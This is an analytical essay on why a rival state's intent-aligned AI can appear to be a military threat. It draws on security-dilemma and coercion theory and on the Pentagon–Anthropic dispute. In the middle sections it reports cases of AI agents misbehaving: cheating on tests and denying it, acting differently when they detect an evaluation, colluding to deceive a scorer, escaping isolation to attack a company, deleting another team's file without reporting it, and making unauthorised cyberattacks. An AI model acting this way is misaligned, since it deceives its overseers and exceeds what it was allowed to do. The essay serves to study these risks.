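# Why a Rival State's Obedient AI Can Look Like a Military Threat

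## What is intent alignment, and why would a rival state fear it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body the system serves, such as a user, a company or a ministry. Researchers mostly study intent alignment as a way to prevent accidents and keep AI systems under human control. But when the principal is a government, successful alignment also gives it a more dependable instrument of military force. It may also help the government coerce other states, which means getting them to act, or not to act, by threatening harm that it can still withhold. Other governments may therefore feel less safe when a rival's work on AI safety goes well.

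The reasoning behind this worry combines a 2018 definition from AI research with a 1950 theory from international relations.

### What intent alignment covers

The definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want it to do, and gave the example of a system that works towards a world full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

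Suppose a government owns a capable AI model and installs identical copies in a state hospital and the headquarters of its missile forces. At the hospital, the model assigns beds, checks drug doses and orders supplies. At the headquarters, it schedules maintenance, plans the movements of mobile launchers and prepares lists of targets. Each copy does its best to work out what the person in charge wants, asks when an instruction is unclear, and stops when someone in authority tells it to. The two copies are equally intent aligned and differ only in whom they serve and what those people want.

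An intent-aligned AI therefore need not have good values. Christiano set aside the question of which goals are right and kept only the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. A model that plans a strike on a city because the commanding general wants one fits his definition. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise separate the technical question of how to align an AI from the ethical question of what to align it with. A commentary from the American research organisation RAND, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers can use RLHF equally well to instil a regard for freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

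Alignment is also separate from competence. Christiano used the term to describe an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for someone, wrongly thinking they prefer them to oranges, is still aligned. So is the hospital model if it misreads a chart and recommends the wrong dose, and so is the missile-command model if it mistakes a weather balloon for an incoming warhead. Better knowledge would make each a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. A foreign government has to watch both qualities, because an aligned system is little use in war if it can't plan, and even a brilliant planner may be no use at all if it ignores its orders.

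Intent alignment also does not protect third parties. In *Aligned with whom?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which concerns the operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers the effects on everyone else. If the hospital model secures its antibiotics by buying the whole regional stock, and a clinic across the border runs out, the model does well on direct alignment but badly on social alignment. In the missile command, the ability to harm outsiders may be exactly what the principal wants from the system.

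Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what counts as an intention in a machine, or exactly what it means for a person to want something. The second question is even harder to answer for a government, because the minister, the general and the officer on duty may want different things. For a rival's purposes, it is enough to define an aligned system roughly as one that reliably carries out what the chain of command intends. "Obedient" is a fair everyday word for such a system, as long as it includes asking for clarification and following the purpose of an order as well as its letter.

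Commercial developers do not aim only for obedience. In the constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic names itself, the businesses that build on its software and the end users as the model's principals, and offers guidance on weighing helpfulness to them against other values. States may want fewer such limits on obedience. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect governments and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

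### The security dilemma

A rival can worry its neighbours even if its interests are not aggressive, because what one state does to make itself safer can make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named this situation the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to fear that others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the rest less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power.

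*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that protective measures are seldom as harmless between states as they are within a country. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size was bound to menace any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. They tended to overlook that their own fleet could already threaten German trade and colonies in any quarrel. Jervis concluded that the British navy was an instrument of coercion whether or not Britain meant it to be.

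A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprinted in a footnote, illustrates the spiral. It dealt with railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where British and Russian interests met. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, they would waste a good deal of money, but Britain would at least not fall behind, so it was better off building. The memorandum thus treated the same kind of railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian. As Jervis pointed out, it also left out the possibility that neither side would build.

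Scholars call this pattern the spiral model. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), it describes how states "that are seeking only security can fuel competition and strain political relations." Hostile intent would speed up the spiral, but Jervis gave two reasons why it can start without such intent. First, the instruments can do harm whatever their owner intends. Second, leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour that trusts today's government still has to consider the next one and what it may want once it is stronger. Jervis held that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

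Obedient AI has both of the features that start a spiral. First, the missile-command model may exist only to protect the launchers from a surprise attack, but the tracking, planning and readiness work it does for that purpose would also be useful in launching one. Second, when a new government takes over the chain of command, an intent-aligned system tries to do what that government wants rather than what the leaders who first commissioned it wanted.

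Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two states may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. They warn that the mere possibility of one country reaching superintelligence first, and thereby gaining dominance, could set off an intense security dilemma.

### What an adversary faces

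How much a rival's success at alignment matters depends on how capable its AI is. The table shows how alignment and capability combine, from an adversary's point of view.

| | The rival's AI does not do what its government wants | The rival's AI does what its government wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak AI** | An unreliable tool. Most failures hurt the rival itself: muddled bed lists in the hospital, a launcher sent to the wrong depot. A failure during a crisis could still alarm its neighbours. | A dependable tool with modest effects: shorter queues in the hospital, better-maintained launchers. The adversary faces a slightly more efficient opponent. |
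| **Strong AI** | A powerful system that no government commands. The rival cannot count on it as a weapon, and no state, the rival included, can count on being safe from it. | A powerful system under the rival's command. The adversary's safety depends on what the rival's government wants, now and later. |

In the upper row, obedience makes little difference. In the lower row, it determines what kind of danger the adversary faces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the two strong cases for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that loses control of such a system jeopardises the security of every state, while a state that keeps control of one directly threatens the survival of its peers. The paper distinguishes two levels of threat from a controlled system. At the lower level, the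 owner could subdue opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, for example by destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. At the higher level, the system would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave the fate of rivals to the owner's will.

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that rational, well-informed states would see a competitor's superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They also argue that such a system would concentrate power dangerously even if its makers kept it under control. They conclude that states would do better to restrain themselves together, and they consider this achievable.

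Real systems do not fall neatly into four boxes, because obedience and strength both come in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the degree of obedience an operator needs depends on the context. A model that follows instructions nine times in ten might be useful in the hospital's supply office, where a clerk checks every order, but it would be too unreliable to move missiles. They also think the tension between misalignment and misuse may exist for weaker, present-day AI, with lower stakes.

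### The argument in five steps

The case for fearing a rival's obedient AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Obedience makes a capable AI usable as force. A commander can entrust a military task to a system only if it will do what the command intends.
2. Obedience makes threats more effective. A government that controls the instrument can threaten to use it and can also promise to hold it back.
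3. The techniques that produce obedience also raise capability.
4. Outsiders cannot tell whether a state wants obedient AI for protective or for aggressive purposes.
5. Therefore a rival's success at alignment does not reassure its adversaries.

The conclusion is modest, since a government may take no comfort from a rival's success and still prefer it to a strong AI that obeys nobody. The argument could also hold without premise 3, the link between obedience and capability. The conclusion already has support if obedience makes AI usable as force or as a threat and outsiders cannot tell what the rival intends. Premise 3 adds another reason for concern. Even a neighbour convinced that today's model will only ever serve hospitals might worry if the training that made it obedient had also made it a better engineer and planner.

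The claim about usable force (premise 1) is the least disputed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that deliberate misuse of a very capable AI depends on sufficient alignment, because operators cannot carry out plans with a system they cannot control. RAND expects more robust and controllable AI to be used in strategically important civilian and military work. It is unclear how much obedience a given military task requires, and how much force a state can already use without it. The claim about threats (premise 2) is less secure, because people also fear weapons that their owners only partly control.

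The claim that alignment techniques raise capability (premise 3) is far more disputed. Christiano's definition cannot establish it. If alignment concerns motives and capability concerns ability, only evidence about actual training methods can connect them. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use the term "capability externalities" for performance gains that accompany safety gains, and give RLHF as their example. They do not extend the point to all safety research. They considered work on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI systems are doing suitable for cooperation even between rivals. The dispute is about both how large the gains are and which techniques bring them.

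Whether outsiders can read a state's purposes (premise 4) is at least as contested. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, or "trample" them, and finds that this would be hard. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a peaceful one from looking restrained until it has the advantage, so it has every reason to imitate the peaceful state's gestures. Private ownership of the technology may not reassure adversaries either. The paper cites research on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. A foreign ministry might see the hospital model in much the same way.

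As one possible answer, Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to help trample another country, even at their own operator's request. In the missile command, this might be a model that plans the protection of the launchers but declines to plan a first strike. Such a model is no longer fully intent aligned with the general giving the order, and it reassures the rival because the state has given up that obedience. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can remove them cheaply. An adversary would also have to verify that every system, known or secret, carries the restriction.

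Patell and Guest nevertheless doubt that adversaries need proof. A government may be unsure whether AI can give a state a decisive advantage, whether its rival is on course to get one, and whether the rival would use it to trample others. Given these doubts, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep the government from going to war to stop the rival's project.

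## How does reliable obedience turn a capable AI into usable military force?

Before a capable model becomes part of a fighting force, people have to test it, trust it and give it authority to act. It may have the most military value later, when it works unattended for long periods or when many copies act at once. Unreliability can stop the process at any of these points. How much obedience helps make a capable AI usable as force therefore depends on how much of this unreliability comes from disobedience rather than error.

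### Testing and trust

Suppose the missile command wants its model to disperse the mobile launchers whenever an attack seems likely. If the model were conventional software, engineers could trace its rules to check that it would do this. They cannot do so with a neural network, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research organisation. A neural network's behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of weights, so testers have to watch what the model does and generalise from that.

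To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers need to see it succeed about 3,000 times in a row under conditions that resemble a real war.

Misalignment can make good test results misleading. CNAS describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in obstacle courses. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. The launcher model could fail in the same way if every exercise took place in wooded country and it learned to send launchers to the nearest forest. The fault would appear only when it had to hide launchers on a plain.

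Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In certain misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour became more common. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how such a model will behave in the field.

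Commanders also depend on what a system reports. If it falsely reports that a broken-down launcher has arrived, the commander will not know to send another. CNAS notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes fabricated facts, or claimed to have done things it had not done, in conversations typical of ordinary use. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models took banned shortcuts in one set of cyber tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. When testers asked about the shortcuts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI looks for cheating in its tests with an automated monitor, and warns that the monitor may miss some of it.

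### Delegation

When organisations doubt an AI system, they usually limit what it can see and do. In CNAS's examples, analysis systems work with restricted data, planning systems cannot execute decisions, and cyber systems run in closed environments under human supervision. But a planning system would be more useful with a connection to the command network, and a cyber system would work best with access to the open internet. As models improve, the pressure to relax these limits grows, but operators can't safely do so until they are confident in a model's alignment.

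In the missile command, an officer might approve every step of a dispersal. If the plan has 100 steps and each approval takes five minutes, the approvals take more than eight hours, far too long if enemy missiles may already be on their way. The officer also has to stay in contact with the system, and an enemy will try to cut the connection. A more reliable model lets the command remove the officer from most steps, and much of the military gain comes from doing so.

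Refusals can also make a system unusable. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A missile crew under attack cannot wait for a fix the way a public-health agency might.

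### The arithmetic of long missions

Suppose a mission has n steps, a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one failed step ruins the mission. If a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the mission succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step mission then succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%.

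| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's failure rate falls to a tenth, it can attempt a mission about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement that is hardly noticeable in a short demonstration can therefore make a system reliable enough to work alone for a week.

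Both assumptions are simplifications. A system that repairs its own mistakes can survive a failed step. If it is 99% reliable at each step, repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as raising its reliability to 99.9%. CNAS argues that misalignment is especially harmful here because a misaligned system may keep working towards the wrong objective and counteract attempts to correct it, whereas a merely unreliable one may correct its course.

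Failures may also cluster, for example in missions in fog. In the extreme case, one mission in a hundred fails at every step and the other 99 go perfectly. Reliability per step still averages 99%, but 99% of missions succeed, so pⁿ may underestimate a single system's chance of completing a mission. Clustered failures are a serious danger for a large force of identical systems, however, because they may all fail in the same conditions.

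### Many copies at once

Suppose the missile command installs one copy of the model on each of 100 launchers, and each copy has a 90% chance of completing its dispersal. If failures are independent, about 90 launchers arrive, and the number almost never falls below 80. If failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 90% chance that all 100 arrive and a 10% chance that none do. The average is 90 in both cases, but a commander can plan for the loss of about ten launchers far more easily than for a 10% chance of losing them all. Spare launchers running the same model would not help in the correlated case, because they would fail along with the rest.

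If the correlation between any two copies' failures is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of launchers that arrive rises from about 3 to about 10.

Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they share the same weights. If an enemy finds a deception that works on one copy, it may work on all of them. CNAS warns that a model family that dominated national security work could become a single point of failure. It suggests that agencies using AI in sensitive settings consider buying from at least two independent developers.

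Messages between copies can spread faults further. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass an automated check instead of doing the task. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

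These agents were trying to pass checks on their work, and nobody has shown that the same figures would hold in a military network. But the results give reason to doubt that copies act independently wherever they can read one another's output. A command could cut the messages between launchers, but it would lose the coordination that makes a large force of copies attractive.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that happened outside any such experiment. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

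### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

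Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In the same tests, Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. These rates matter to any armed force that wants to run AI without depending on a supplier, because open-weight models are the easiest to obtain.

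The figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks and a mission consists of 100 independent tasks of the same kind, then by the reliability formula only about 45% of missions would be free of cheating. At a rate of 4.1%, fewer than 2% would be free of cheating. These rough estimates probably overstate the problem, because many military tasks offer no tempting shortcut and a cheat does not necessarily ruin a mission.

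A low score on one test also does not guarantee good behaviour on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity evaluations, and did so more often than two previous OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

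### Alignment as the limit on deployment

In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could become the binding constraint on deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. The first half of the argument was that society would respond to AGI intensely, if clumsily, as it did to covid-19 in early 2020, when it seemed indifferent and then went into lockdown within weeks. Aschenbrenner expected that boards, employees, journalists and governments would not let a developer release a system that had, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

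Current alignment methods rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise a system that hands them 100,000 lines of code too complicated to understand. A developer might therefore build AGI but be unable to show that it was safe, and that doubt alone could keep it out of use. Aschenbrenner concluded that even someone who cared only about beating China should invest much more in alignment. The conclusion holds even without a fear of extinction, because a company could hardly deploy a model across the economy if it might break the law.

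CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from the operator's perspective. Until now, military AI has mostly been too weak for consequential work. As it becomes more capable, CNAS expects a lack of trust to become what limits its use, and the decisive advantage to go to whichever country can deploy systems it can rely on.

Events since 2023 only partly support Aschenbrenner. Developers have released many models that cheat in a measurable share of tests, despite public concern. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Outside scrutiny also constrains a secret military programme less than a consumer product. A commander's need for a dependable tool is harder to escape, because it remains even if nobody outside the armed forces objects.

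### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over who may decide what a military model does. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

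In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to permit any lawful use in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

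Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

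Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. In a supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Two days after the memorandum's date, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

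Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found for Anthropic on most of its claims. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She also found no factual basis for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

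Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal of the ruling was likely. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement supporting the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

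The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the second designation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed that refusal and said the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority was concerned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

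The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon values obedience to itself. It was willing to give up a model that its own secretary called exquisite in order to avoid two limits on use. It may not have expected to lose much, however, because Hegseth believed that other suppliers would accept his terms. The designation itself is weaker evidence because, given Judge Lin's finding of retaliation, it may have had more to do with punishing a critic than with military need. The demand for all lawful uses is stronger evidence because it predates the public quarrel and, from January, applied to every supplier.

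The case also shows that a model's obedience to a government depends on more than its training. The two limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon refused to give a second party a say over the system's use. The appeals court also considered the possibility that a company might build its own limits into later models. A foreign government has reason to watch how such disputes end, because a military that wins them gets a system that serves only its chain of command.

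### Objections

Not all military use requires high reliability. Armies have long fielded weapons that sometimes fail. In 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The Patriot stayed in service despite these failures. Fox News reported that the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions.

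Commanders can often make up for an unreliable weapon by using more of it. If each attempt at a mission has a 37% chance of success, three independent attempts give about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. But this works only if the failures are independent and a failed attempt does little harm. A misaligned system may meet neither condition, since every copy may competently pursue the same wrong objective. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things. A more capable model would hit them more often. Even so, imperfect AI can already be useful under close supervision, and better alignment extends the range of work that a military can hand over to it.

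Reliability covers much more than alignment. A perfectly obedient launcher model might still fail because of a broken sensor or a forged signal. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) complain that people in AI now use "safety" to mean alignment. In the older engineering sense, a safe system does not endanger its surroundings, whatever the cause, and engineers judge it against a threshold of acceptable risk that society has set in advance. Khlaaf and West argue that many AI systems would fail the established standards for military equipment, and that rushing them into service could give adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

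How much obedience matters depends on what causes a model's failures. Suppose a model fails at 1% of steps, so it completes about 37% of 100-step missions. Perfect alignment would raise that to only about 40% if disobedience causes a tenth of the failures, but to about 90% if it causes nine-tenths. Nobody has published such a breakdown for a military system, and Gray Swan's figures cover only cheating. A rival that reads about progress in alignment therefore cannot easily tell how much usable force that progress adds.

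Large organisations also adopt technology slowly. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for classified work. Developers have to train a replacement for a deployed Claude model rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers then test the replacement before anyone may use it in operations. These delays would give other states time to respond to a breakthrough in alignment.

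Delays in adopting a new system are not always long. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around the time the company announced it in April 2026, even though the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Some of the usual delay occurs because buyers cannot tell whether a system will do what they want, and better evidence of alignment could shorten that part. Militaries would still need to train crews and connect the model to the sensors, radios and vehicles it is supposed to direct.

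## Does an obedient AI make a government's threats more effective?

A government can benefit from military force without using it. If a neighbour believes the force would work, the government can threaten to use it and bargain over what the neighbour must do to be left alone. In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) treated the power to hurt as bargaining power and worked out what makes threats succeed. On Schelling's account, an obedient AI could make a threat more effective by making harm more certain if the neighbour refuses and by helping the government hold back if the neighbour complies.

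### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which aims to make an opponent do something. Suppose the government that owns the missile-command model objects to a neighbour's plan for a radar station near their border. Threatening to cut off the neighbour's electricity if construction begins would be deterrence. If the station already exists, threatening to cut off the electricity until the neighbour dismantles it would be compellence.

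Schelling explains in the book's second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", that compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A government that wants to deter can set up its threat and wait, because the opponent has to make the first move. A government that wants to compel has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. It often has to start the punishment and continue until the opponent gives way, so it needs a punishment it can both sustain and stop.

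In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew. A government would have similar leverage if it had an AI that could black out a few districts, limit the damage to them, and restore the power on command.

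Every threat also needs an assurance. A guard who shouts "one more step and I shoot" has to convince the intruder that stopping will prevent the shot. When a threat is meant to deter, the assurance tends to become more credible over time, because each quiet day shows that the guard doesn't shoot people who stay back. If the guard instead demands that the intruder retreat a mile, the assurance is harder to prove in advance, because the guard may next demand a second mile.

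### When a target gives in

Schelling's two requirements lead to a simple condition. Let H be the harm the government threatens and c the neighbour's loss from doing what the government demands, in the same units. Let p be the probability that the harm follows if the neighbour defies the demand, and q the probability that it follows even if the neighbour complies.

A neighbour that defies the threat expects to lose pH. A neighbour that complies pays c and still expects to lose qH. It therefore does better to give in when c + qH is less than pH, or:

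c < (p − q)H

A threat has no force if q is as high as p, however terrible the harm. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that targets often defy strong states because they expect punishment either way. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives the 2017 WannaCry attack as an example. Hackers linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each victim's data. They gave victims little reason to expect their files back if they paid, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

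With purely illustrative numbers, let H be 100. The table shows the largest demand that the neighbour would accept.

| | Harm follows compliance 30% of the time (q = 0.3) | Harm follows compliance 5% of the time (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm follows defiance 60% of the time (p = 0.6)** | 30 | 55 |
| **Harm follows defiance 90% of the time (p = 0.9)** | 60 | 85 |

Suppose the neighbour would lose 50 by dismantling the radar station. With an unreliable force (p = 0.6 and q = 0.3), the government's threat can enforce demands only up to 30, so the neighbour keeps the station. If alignment raises p to 0.9 and lowers q to 0.05, the limit rises to 85 and the neighbour gives in, even though the threatened blackout is no worse than before. Better assurances account for nearly as much of this increase as the more certain threat does.

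The government's leverage depends on how likely the neighbour thinks the AI is to obey. If the neighbour does not know that the AI has become more obedient, the government gains no extra leverage.

### How much of p and q depends on obedience

The probability p that harm follows defiance is the probability that the government gives the order multiplied by the probability that its forces then carry it out. Suppose the government is 90% likely to give the order and its AI is two-thirds likely to carry it out. Then p is 0.6, and perfect obedience would raise it to 0.9. If the AI is already certain to carry out the order but the government is only 60% likely to give it, p is also 0.6, and better alignment would not raise it. A more reliable AI therefore matters most to a government that nobody doubts would give the order.

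The probability q also has two sources. One is that the forces may punish a target that has complied because a person or system fails to stop them. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and ordered preparations for a raid to make the threat more credible. The city surrendered, but the order to hold back reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Obedient AI with good communications could make such failures rarer.

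But the government may also choose to punish a target that has complied, and an obedient AI removes none of the sources of this risk that Pauly describes. A coercer may tie several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. Its allies or domestic politicians may want more than it does and have their own means of punishing the target. The target's concessions may also reveal secrets that lead the coercer to demand more.

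### Power can weaken assurances

Alignment may even make assurances less believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that a stronger state's threats are more believable because it is more likely to win a war. For the same reason, it has less to fear from making another demand later, so its promises not to do so are less believable.

The researchers tested this in March 2018 by giving 1,028 Americans a story about a 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over another group of islands, while others read that it had then pressed Vietnam for more.

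When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The respondents were ordinary citizens reacting to an imaginary crisis, but Cebul and colleagues expect similar effects among political leaders, though perhaps stronger or weaker.

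If obedient AI makes a government much stronger, the neighbour has to weigh the lower risk of accidental punishment against the government's greater temptation to demand more. Suppose alignment raises p to 0.9 and eliminates accidental punishment, but the neighbour now thinks that even if it complies, there is a 60% chance that the government will make further demands and punish it anyway. Then (p − q)H is only 30, the same as with the unreliable force.

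A government can reduce this fear by keeping its promises, but it can also lose its reputation for keeping them. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving assurances that the United States would not seek regime change. In 2011 the United States and Britain helped topple the regime. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media cited Libya's fate. More obedient American forces would not have made the proposal more reassuring.

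The argument that obedience improves assurances is therefore strongest when the target mainly fears accidents or unruly forces, and much weaker when it fears what the coercer's leaders want.

### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

An obedient AI may also make a government more willing to order the use of force. A leader who wants to use force usually needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

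Suppose an unprovoked attack needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each 95% likely to obey. If they decide independently, there is only about a 36% chance that all 20 obey. But officers watch what their colleagues do, so they may obey or refuse together. Either way, a leader who expects refusals may never give the order. An intent-aligned AI that replaced the officers would remove this obstacle.

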